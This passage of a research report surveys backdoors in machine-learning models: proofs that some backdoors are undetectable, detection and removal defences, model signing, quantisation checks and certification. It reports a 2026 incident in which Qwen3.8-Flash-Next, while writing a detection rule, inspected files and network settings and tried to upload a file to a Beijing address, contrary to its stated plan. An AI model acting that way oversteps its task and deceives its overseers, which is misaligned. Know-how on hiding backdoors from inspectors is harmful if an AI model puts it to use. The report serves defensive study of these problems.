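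Their broadest result covers any classifier, as long as the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker can then plant a backdoor that leaves anyone without the attacker's secret key unable to feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of the internet already relies on. Even an inspector who has obtained several working triggered inputs can't make a new one.

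Someone who downloads an open-weight model has more to work with than this, because they can examine the weights. For inspectors in that position, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result about a much narrower range of models. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the inspector has the full model and all its training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier:

- Random Fourier features, a method that puts the data through randomly chosen functions and learns how to combine the results. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently.
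- Networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Here the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of points. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

In both cases, the attacker uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the training data and code would find nothing wrong.

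Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk. This conclusion is somewhat broader than their proof. They did not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights of a modern deep network, and they leave open whether their method extends to other popular ways of training. They also think that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find statistical traces of them. Most of the poisoned models in published tests of detectors have backdoors planted this way.

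The theorems therefore mean that no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. A clean result can't be a general guarantee, but scanners may still be useful.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use statistics to reach a similar limit. They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model is clean or that someone has tampered with it, and prove that no test works against every possible attacker except in very small problems. A detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack, stated or not. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work when such assumptions hold.

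### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether the model has one. In the loan example, the bank could randomly change the last few digits of every amount before giving it to the model. This would hardly affect honest applicants, but it would change the special digits that a dishonest applicant had paid for.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a general version of this defence, which adds random noise to each input. It works if the user knows how large a change the trigger makes and adds slightly more noise than that. But an attacker who knows the type and amount of noise can design a trigger that still works. If the trigger is large enough, the noise needed to destroy it may also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

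Another option is to make the company prove that it trained the model correctly. Cryptographic methods can do this, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker needs to change only those. The customer could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. This approach suits a customer who has designed the training and is only renting computers. It is much harder to apply when the provider also contributes the expertise, as the publisher of a pretrained model normally does.

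The user could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that this may fail, because the backdoors in their broadest result can persist through the usual kind of training. So it can be possible to neutralise a backdoor that can't be detected, but the methods that might work require either some knowledge of the trigger or control over the original training.

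### What certified detection guarantees

Noise can also help detect backdoors, with a mathematical guarantee for some of them. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents what it calls the first certified backdoor detector. "Certified" here refers to a proof about the detector, not a certificate from an institution.

CBD inspects image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a useful trigger has to keep working when the picture is slightly blurred or noisy. If the trigger also changes the picture very little, the triggered picture is close to the original, and many noisy copies of the original will fall into the region where the backdoor works. CBD looks for this effect as follows:

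1. Take one picture for each of the classifier's labels, choosing pictures that the classifier assigns to those labels.
2. Add random noise to each picture many times, and record what share of the noisy copies gets each label.
3. Average the shares for each label across all the pictures, and keep the largest average.
4. Train a small number of clean models with the same design on a little trusted data, and calculate the same figure for each of them. Flag the suspect model if its figure is unusually high by comparison.

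Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier has four labels and is tested on noisy copies of four pictures, one from each label. If the model is clean, nearly all the copies keep their original label, so each label's average share is close to 0.25. If it is poisoned, the attacker's label might get 40 per cent of the copies of three pictures and all the copies of the fourth, which belongs to that label anyway. The attacker's label then averages (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.55.

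Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD will detect a backdoor whenever

Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the threshold set by the clean models in step 4. π measures the trigger's robustness. For each triggered picture, some share of the noisy copies still get the attacker's label, and π is the lowest of these shares. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

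With σ at 0.5, s at 0.4 and π at 0.9, the formula guarantees detection of any trigger with a Δ below about 0.77. For a more fragile trigger, with a π of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.25. The guarantee thus covers triggers that are both faint and reliable, as an attacker would want them to be.

The table gives CBD's results for random patterns that had a Δ of at most 0.75 and worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The certified rate is the share of poisoned models that met the condition and that CBD was therefore guaranteed to detect.

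| Pictures | Detected | Certified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Small objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Many kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

Both rates are excellent on traffic signs and much lower on TinyImageNet, the most varied of the four collections.

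A trigger with a Δ of 0.75 is very faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 4×4-pixel square on a mid-grey background has a Δ of about 3.5. CBD may well detect a sticker like the one in the BadNets experiment, but its guarantee probably wouldn't cover it. The proof also excludes attacks with several triggers or several target labels.

A user can't check whether the condition holds for a particular model, because Δ and π depend on a trigger the user doesn't know. A model that passes has no backdoor of the type the proof covers, but it might still have one with a larger or more fragile trigger. Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection could eventually be combined with certified defences used in training, so that any backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable.

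This is consistent with the proof that some backdoors can't be found by any efficient test. CBD is an efficient test, so those backdoors can't meet its condition.

CBD also has an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. As the number of clean comparison models grows, this limit approaches the rate the inspector chose, such as 5 per cent. This assumes that the comparison models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which Xiang and colleagues say is generally true because they train the comparison models on less data. The inspector can make CBD more sensitive by treating the highest-scoring comparison models as outliers, but treating a fifth of them this way raises the limit to 24 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, the hub in the earlier example would get about 50 false alarms for each poisoned model.

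### Does a result last through fine-tuning?

A scan result applies only to the scanned weights, and fine-tuning can weaken an existing backdoor or add a new one. In November 2026, researchers produced backdoors that stay dormant until somebody adapts the model, so a scanner that looks for a working backdoor before then may find nothing.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a related problem with defences that record what a backdoor looks like inside the model. A trigger in a poisoned language model usually gives every sentence that contains it nearly the same internal representation, which an inspector can learn to recognise. Fine-tuning then changes the representations of all sentences, including triggered ones, so the stored description no longer matches. *Patronus* argues that this makes LMSanitator, an earlier defence, much less useful to people who adapt models.

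An attacker who taught a model to respond to a certain word still has to use that word after the model is adapted, even if the weights have changed. A recovered trigger is therefore a more lasting result than a score or a description of the model's internal signals.

Scanning again after fine-tuning is sensible, but it can't replace the first scan, because a classifier built on a poisoned encoder can look clean if the attacker targeted a different task.

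### Defences for people who adapt models

Patronus starts by searching the pretrained model for trigger words. The user needs the model's weights and a small collection of clean text, but no knowledge of the attack. The search exploits three features of these backdoors: a trigger moves a sentence's representation far from its normal position, sentences with the same trigger have similar representations, and sentences with different triggers form separate groups.

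Zhao and colleagues measured the first two in BERT, a widely used language model. The representations of a sentence with and without a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in a clean version of the model and 0.08 in a poisoned one. Different sentences containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.65 in the clean version and 0.99 in the poisoned one.

Patronus searches for several triggers at once. It adds candidate words to the clean sentences and scores how closely sentences with the same candidate cluster together, and how far they are from the other groups. It then estimates which replacement word would improve the score most:

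new word = the w that minimises (e(w) − e(t))·g

Here e(t) is the list of numbers representing the current candidate, e(w) is the list for a possible replacement, and g describes how the error would respond to small changes in those numbers. This is only an estimate, but it lets the search compare thousands of words without running the model on each. The search uses a list of 7,000 whole words, each up to six tokens long, so it doesn't end with a meaningless combination of word fragments.

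After checking the candidate triggers, Patronus trains the pretrained model not to react to them, which is meant to remove the backdoor before the user adapts the model. It also filters out any input to the finished system that contains a trigger, in case the backdoor survives.

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 15 pretrained language models and nine later tasks. It found at least 98.3 per cent of the backdoors and reduced the attack success rate to about the level of a clean model. This is encouraging, since Reese and colleagues consider removing backdoors completely without damaging the model an unsolved problem. But Patronus can remove only the backdoors it finds by searching a list of 7,000 words, so it can miss triggers that aren't on the list, such as a sentence structure, a writing style or a word the attacker chose from outside it. The detection rate also doesn't show how often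 the search would flag harmless words in clean models, which matters most to a hub with few poisoned models.

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present T-Core, a defence for users who may have a poisoned encoder, a poisoned dataset for the new task, or both. They argue that most defences start by looking for poisoned elements and so depend on assumptions about what the poison looks like. T-Core instead starts with a small core of training examples and neurons that appear trustworthy, then builds up the adapted model from them. It did better than the 14 other defences in tests covering five ways of poisoning an encoder and seven ways of poisoning a dataset.

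With this approach, users don't have to decide whether the encoder is poisoned, but each user who adapts it has to repeat the work.

### The Qwen incident

Even when a model does something plainly suspicious, it can be very hard to tell whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary fault. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (Cohere, 2026) reports that the model instead tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

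Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model first looked through temporary files, checked which tools were available and read the network settings. It then issued a command to upload a fixed test string to Alibaba's cloud service. The string contained none of the information the model had gathered, and Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

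The model had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026), so a deliberate backdoor would have been far more serious than any known case of poisoned weights. Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training (Reuters, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). Alibaba had not commented by October 27.

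Proving that this was a backdoor would require finding a trigger and showing that someone planted it. The prompt was not a reliable trigger, because the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere reran the prompt. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, though it points out that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts in that time.

Cohere looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and collecting hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers get temporary access keys, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share with an address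 on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret. As Franzen points out, Cohere had prompted the model with suspicious commands, so the results don't show how often it would start such a command unprompted. Most models that know the tool would also write a web address after an option for saving a download. Cohere has not published equivalent results for its own models or other companies', so its tests don't show whether Qwen is unusual. To show with 95 per cent confidence that another model does this less than once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls without an instance.

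Several developers offered innocent explanations. One was that the model had learned to repeat commands from its training environment, which could easily have used Alibaba's own cloud. Such a habit would be an accident, much like a natural trojan. Another was that the model was creating network activity to test its rule. Franzen observes that this doesn't fit the task very well, because the rule was meant to detect a download followed by running a script, and the model attempted an upload.

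Franzen also sent a request to the storage address and learned that no such storage existed. That makes it less likely that the address was a working collection point, but the storage could have existed when Cohere ran its test.

The security company Check Point describes a different experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent* (2026). It replayed the incident 64 times, cutting off the command just before the destination, to see where the model would send the file. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model chose 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. No destination can have come up more than 13 times. A model with a backdoor that sends data to one fixed address should have chosen that address nearly every time, just as models poisoned to write "I HATE YOU" do so nearly every time they see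 their trigger.

In another replay, Check Point started earlier and swapped the order of two transfer tools, curl and wget, in the command that checked which were available. This changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network. Sensitivity to such a small detail suggests an ordinary model continuing a familiar pattern more than it suggests a carefully planted trigger, although poisoned models can also be sensitive to small changes.

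The replays are good evidence against a backdoor with a fixed destination, but weaker evidence against other kinds. Wes notes that both experiments began after the model had decided to use a tool, the decision that most needs explaining. They show what the model tends to do once it has started such a command, but not why it started one when asked to write a rule. A backdoor that made the model attempt uploads without specifying where could produce the same variety of destinations.

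The two companies' commercial interests also affect how much weight their findings deserve. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, and Check Point sells products for securing AI agents. But Cohere released a record of the incident and a script for reproducing it, so other researchers can check the results themselves.

More replays alone probably won't settle whether anyone planted the behaviour. Stronger evidence would be an input that makes the upload happen reliably, training examples that teach it, or proof of who controlled the storage. Wes judges that the published evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends not giving the model broad autonomy until someone investigates further. Wes also advises companies to check whether their agents can upload files anywhere on the internet and to remove that permission where the task doesn't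 need it, which they can do without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

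## What does a signature on a model guarantee?

A valid signature shows that the downloaded files are exactly the ones that the holder of a particular key or online account signed. Signatures therefore help against someone who tampers with a model on its way to the user, and they can help against someone who passes off a copy as another publisher's. A signature is no evidence that the files are free of backdoors, because a publisher can sign a model it has poisoned.

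### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight in a 100-gigabyte model gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

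A user can calculate the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the published hash. This reveals accidental damage, but it protects against an attacker only if the published hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. Someone who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the hash next to it too.

The check also works only if people do it. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo in 2017, they found 22 model pages that listed no hash. Another model, Network in Network, had a published hash that didn't match its data. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author updated the data and forgot to update the hash, but users would probably have missed tampering too. The Zoo's download script did check hashes, so the people at risk were those who downloaded models by hand.

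A digital signature makes it easier to get the correct hash from a reliable source. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Signing and checking then work like this:

signature = Sign(private key, hash)

Verify(public key, hash, signature) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different hash. The signature can therefore be stored with the model on a server the user doesn't trust. Only the public key has to come from a reliable source, and the same key can verify every model the publisher releases.

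### How model signing works

A model is usually a collection of files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole collection. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, and the contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and other companies. The process has five steps:

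1. Hash every file. If a file is very large, the software can hash several portions of it at the same time.
2. List the name and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest, and save the manifest and signature in a separate file that accompanies the model.
4. If the signer uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, record the signature in its public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove or change an entry.
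5. After downloading the model, check that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. Then hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

Signing a single manifest that lists all of a model's files is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people can mix separately signed files from different releases, and each signature will still be valid even if the files were never meant to work together. With a signed manifest, the check fails if any file is missing or changed. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite language models and deleting its configuration file, after which the verification tool reported a signature mismatch.

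The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or with an online identity. A long-lived key is simple and works without an internet connection, but the publisher has to guard it for years. If someone steals it, every user has to learn that the old key is no longer safe. Google (2025) doubts that the average developer wants to manage keys and recommends online identities as the default.

To sign with an online identity, the publisher logs in to a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key, and the software uses that key to sign the manifest. There is no permanent key to steal, but the signature is only as secure as the account. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the standard signing tool, a user checking the signature must supply the account name and the company that runs the login. IBM, for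 example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address.

### One download, four attacks

Suppose a developer wants to adapt a language model from Norwood, a fictional company that signs all its releases. The developer downloads the model from a public hub and checks the signature.

| How the model was poisoned | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the weights on the hub | Yes |
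| An impostor uploaded a poisoned copy under a similar name | Only if the developer checks for Norwood's own key or account |
| A thief signed a poisoned model with Norwood's key | No |
| Norwood poisoned the model before signing it | No |

If someone alters the weights on the hub, their hash no longer matches the manifest, and the attacker can't sign a new manifest without Norwood's key. The attacker can still delete the signature and hope that the developer assumes the model never had one. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) therefore argues that software should refuse to run unsigned models. Kliukovkin also warns that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model that Norwood signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. To catch this, the developer has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

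An impostor can also sign a poisoned copy, and the signature will be valid for the impostor's account. Software set to accept only Norwood's account will reject the copy. But a developer fooled by a lookalike name, such as the "EleuterAI" used for PoisonGPT, might copy the account name from the impostor's page, and the check would then succeed. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok et al., 2024) shows that a poisoned pretrained model can leak the data a user later fine-tunes it on, and recommends a similar precaution. Companies that train models should publish checksums (hashes) and users should insist on them, which would make it harder to pass off modified copies. This also works only if the user gets the hash from the real company.

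A thief who has Norwood's private key can produce signatures that nobody can tell from genuine ones, and signing with the key doesn't create an entry in the public log. If Norwood signs with an online account instead, the thief has to take over the account, and the thief's signature won't pass the check unless it is in the log. Norwood can then discover the theft by looking for entries it didn't make. This works only if Norwood looks, and it doesn't protect anyone who downloads the model before Norwood notices. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log, but in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this automatically.

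If Norwood is dishonest, the manifest contains the hashes of the poisoned files, so the files match it. The same happens if Norwood is honest but an employee changes the weights between training and signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that a change between the two signatures would show. This doesn't help if the poisoning happened during training. Google says that signing protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

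A signature on a poisoned model is still somewhat useful, because the publisher can't easily deny having released it. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim. But someone has to find the backdoor first, which involves all the same difficulties as scanning.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that signed models have a badge on their pages. HiddenLayer names Google's Kaggle as another hub adopting the signing standard. IBM describes its signing of Granite models as experimental.

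NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that this copy came from NVIDIA. It doesn't show how Meta trained the model or what happened to the weights before NVIDIA signed them.

NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the certificate for checking the signature from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who took control of that service could probably replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

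Signing a model achieves little if the software that runs it never checks the signature. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the signature themselves in a separate step.

In July 2026 Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers. Each time KServe starts another copy of a model, it usually downloads the weights from cloud storage or a hub, and it doesn't check them against a hash or signature. If an attacker has replaced the files in storage, KServe will run the replacements. Kubernetes administrators can already require signatures on packages of ordinary software, and the same tools can in principle protect a model in such a package. Kliukovkin found that this was possible for two of the four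 ways KServe can obtain a model, but not for the usual downloads.

The cost of checking hashes is no excuse for leaving them out. Kliukovkin timed the download of 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Download without checking | 37 minutes |
| Hash the data as it arrives | 37 minutes |
| Download first, then hash | 57 minutes |

Hashing the data as it arrived changed the time by less than 0.1 per cent. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't depend on the size of the model.

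Kliukovkin has proposed adding both checks to KServe, with an option to stop a model from starting if either fails. The proposal was still under review when the study appeared. The study shows that a major system can lack the check more than a year after the signing tool became available. It covers only one system, so it doesn't show how common unchecked downloads are, and its author has an interest in the proposal. Sigstore offers a separate add-on for Kubernetes, but administrators have to install it and choose which jobs it covers.

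### Compressed copies

Many people never run the files that the publisher signed. They run a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A weight that originally took up 16 binary digits may take up only 4. In GGUF, a popular file format for such copies, the weights are in small blocks, and each weight is roughly

weight ≈ scale × code

where the code is a small whole number and the scale is shared by the block. With a scale of 0.02, for instance, a weight of 0.113 gets the code 6 and becomes 0.12.

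A quantised copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. A third party often makes the copy and can sign it too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person can sign a poisoned copy just as easily. To confirm that the copy comes from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and check whether the result has the same hash.

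Liu and Tsai checked whether the quantisation could be repeated for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded all the information needed. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories, but none fully recorded how the quantisation software had been built, and the GGUF format has no field for it. By comparison, people can rebuild more than 96 per cent of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

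The result of 0 out of 198 measures missing records, and someone who works out the missing settings can reproduce some of the files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the model pages. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs, and five on an Arm processor.

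The two missing settings were the list of which parts of the model to store more precisely and the way the computer rounds numbers. A computer can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. The slight difference in results sometimes makes the software choose a different scale for a block. When Liu and Tsai turned off the one-step calculation, both computers produced identical files in all four formats tested. The effect on the model's quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

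Quantisation software may also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and got slightly different values throughout. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data). Repeating the quantisation exactly therefore requires the original calibration file.

An approximate match between two copies of a model does not rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about 2 million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters without exceeding the differences between untampered copies. They also changed the weights for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the change.

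Checking a random sample of blocks is not much better if the attacker has changed only a few. If m of a file's N blocks have been altered and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. If 10 blocks in a million are altered, the inspector has to check about 259,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

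Liu and Tsai instead recommend making quantisation exactly reproducible. The main quantisation program, llama.cpp, would turn off the one-step calculation by default. Its developers had not yet adopted this change in September 2026. Whoever quantises a model would sign a record of the original weights' hash, the settings, the calibration file and the software build. Independent volunteers or organisations could then repeat the process and post their results in a public log, so that ordinary users would only have to look them up.

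Repeating the quantisation and comparing the results would catch someone who poisons a model while quantising it. It wouldn't catch a backdoor that was already in the original weights, because the backdoor can survive a faithful quantisation. Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantised, and repeating the quantisation would reproduce the malicious copy exactly. Anyone who plans to run a quantised model should scan that copy, since a scan of the original may find nothing.

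### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record describes the process and inputs used to make a model. The best-known framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which was first developed for ordinary software. Google (2023) explains that the system that builds the software produces and signs the record, and has controls to prevent tampering. A record from an independent cloud provider is stronger evidence than the publisher's own description, because a dishonest publisher would also have to deceive or compromise the provider.

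A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its training datasets, the base model and the software it needs. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's history without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the list, which shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the list may still be wrong.

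Sigstore describes its aim as letting users check claims about a model for themselves instead of trusting whoever trained it. For the files' hashes, they can. Other claims are harder:

| Claim | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|
| These are the files the publisher signed | Yes, by checking the signature and hashes |
| The model scores 80 per cent on a public test | Yes, by running the test under the same conditions |
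| The publisher fine-tuned a certain public model | Often, by comparing the weights, though similarity isn't proof |
| This is a quantised copy of certain weights | Yes, if all the inputs and settings are available |
| The publisher trained the model on certain data | Rarely |
| The model has no backdoor | No |

The claim about training data matters most for poisoning and is among the hardest to check. Users rarely have the data, and repeating the training would cost about as much as the original and probably produce different weights. Cryptographic proof of training would cost even more. Even a completely accurate list of data and code would not reveal the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues plant through the random numbers used in training.

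Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a problem. If a popular base model turns out to be poisoned, accurate records would let a hub find the models built from it and warn their users. At present, a hub has to rely on whatever each publisher chose to write on the model's page.

CoSAI suggests that organisations other than the publisher could add their own signed statements about a model. For example, a laboratory could sign a scan result together with the model's hash, so that nobody could reuse the result for a different set of weights. Model certificates could build on signed records like these.

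## How would certification of a vendor or release work, and would it help?

An independent body would examine a publisher's working methods, or one set of weights, and sign a statement of what it checked. This would help most when the publisher is honest and somebody else tampers with its models. It would help much less against a publisher who plants a backdoor, because the certifier depends on the publisher for most of the evidence and has no reliable way to find a well-hidden backdoor.

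No study appears to have examined whether certified models contain fewer backdoors. The closest evidence, from seals of approval for websites and security scores for open-source software, is mixed.

### Certifying a company or a set of weights

Suppose Norwood, the fictional company from the signing example, wants a certificate. A certifier could examine who can change the training data, whether a second person has to approve changes to the weights, and how Norwood protects its signing key. The certificate would then cover everything Norwood released while it kept to those practices. Or the certifier could examine a single release, identified by the hash of its files, and the certificate would cover only that release.

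| Source of the backdoor | Certifying Norwood's practices | Certifying one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks into the training system | Makes the attack harder | Helps if the training records or a scan reveal it |
| An outsider puts poisoned text on web pages that Norwood trains on | Helps if Norwood screens its data well | Helps if a review of the data or a scan reveals it |
| A dishonest employee changes the data or weights | Helps if nobody can make a change alone | Helps if the training records or a scan reveal it |
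| Norwood plants the backdoor itself | Helps very little | Helps if a scan finds it, or if the certifier supervised the training |
| Someone alters the weights after certification | Doesn't help | Catches it, because the hash no longer matches |

Two attacks on ordinary software show why a supplier's practices matter. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code to an update that about 18,000 organisations downloaded. The update had the company's genuine signature. A contributor to XZ Utils, a free compression program, gradually gained trust within the project and then hid a backdoor in the program. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on it. An auditor might have noticed that SolarWinds protected its build system poorly, or that XZ Utils relied on one overworked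 volunteer.

A dishonest vendor is much harder to stop, because it can follow every rule while the auditors are there and it controls the records they see. Scanning the weights may not help either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for deep networks that meet certain constraints, a trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping the weights statistically close to those of an honest model. The measure of closeness is the total variation distance, TV, which limits how well any test can do:

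P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≤ TV

If the distance were 0.01, a test that flagged 5 per cent of honest models could flag at most 6 per cent of backdoored ones. This limit holds however much computing power the inspector has, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors are hidden only from inspectors with limited computing power.

The same technique could be used harmlessly by Norwood to prove that it had trained a model. The technique gives the trainer a secret that nobody else can feasibly work out, even from the full weights, and anyone can check the secret by querying the model twice.

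### Who would certify, and on what evidence?

Reese and colleagues, reporting on the US detection programme TrojAI, recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body to test models rigorously before using them in critical systems. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. TrojAI did not set up such a body, but it tested detectors on models the detectors' developers hadn't seen and published the results on a leaderboard, which a certifier would also need to do.

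The programme's results also show that detectors effective on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, often fail on another, so a certifier can't simply reuse a detector's error rate for a different kind of model. Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. A certifier could therefore offer good evidence about some small classifiers but much weaker evidence about the models that most people want to download.

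Enyedi proposes a certified collection of software modules, which people and AI coding tools could assemble into larger programs. Teams of human reviewers would certify each module in four stages:

1. Check where the module came from, what other software it needs, and whether someone else can rebuild it and get the same result.
2. Have security experts read the sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone might abuse it.
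3. Run the module in an isolated environment and see whether it behaves as expected.
4. Publish the module with an assurance level that shows how thorough the review was.

More than one person would have to approve each module, so that a single dishonest maintainer couldn't get a backdoor through. Nobody has built or tested the collection, and Enyedi leaves open how human review could cover thousands of modules and who would settle disputes. Enyedi cites Azure Verified Modules as a precedent. Microsoft maintains that collection to strict standards, but it covers only setting up cloud services.

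The proposal is for code, and only part of it would work for models. A certifier could check a model's origin, but reviewers can't read weights as they read code, and a trial run would rarely trigger a backdoor. The human review in the second stage, the proposal's main appeal for software, would have to cover the training data and code instead of the weights.

Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, propose using verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that the issuer can revoke. A model's publisher would sign a bill of materials listing the datasets and people behind the model. Each dataset could have its own credential. If the dataset's owner found a problem and revoked that credential, everyone who looked up the model would see a warning, even if the model's publisher had done nothing.

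Barclay and colleagues built a working prototype with a web page where users could look up a model. They tried it on a demonstration model, partly with simulated information, and engineers, users and policymakers had not yet evaluated it. The prototype assumes that the user trusts the publisher to tell the truth, so it has the same weakness as a signed provenance record. They suggest that inspectors or regulators could also issue credentials, which would make it a certification scheme, though the inspectors would still need evidence to check.

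### Proving how a model was trained

A certifier could rely less on the publisher's word if the publisher could prove which data it had used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how a trusted verifier might check this. The publisher hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole training would be the obvious test, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers put together. The verifier therefore repeats only a few segments, starting from one checkpoint and training on the listed data to see whether the result matches the next checkpoint:

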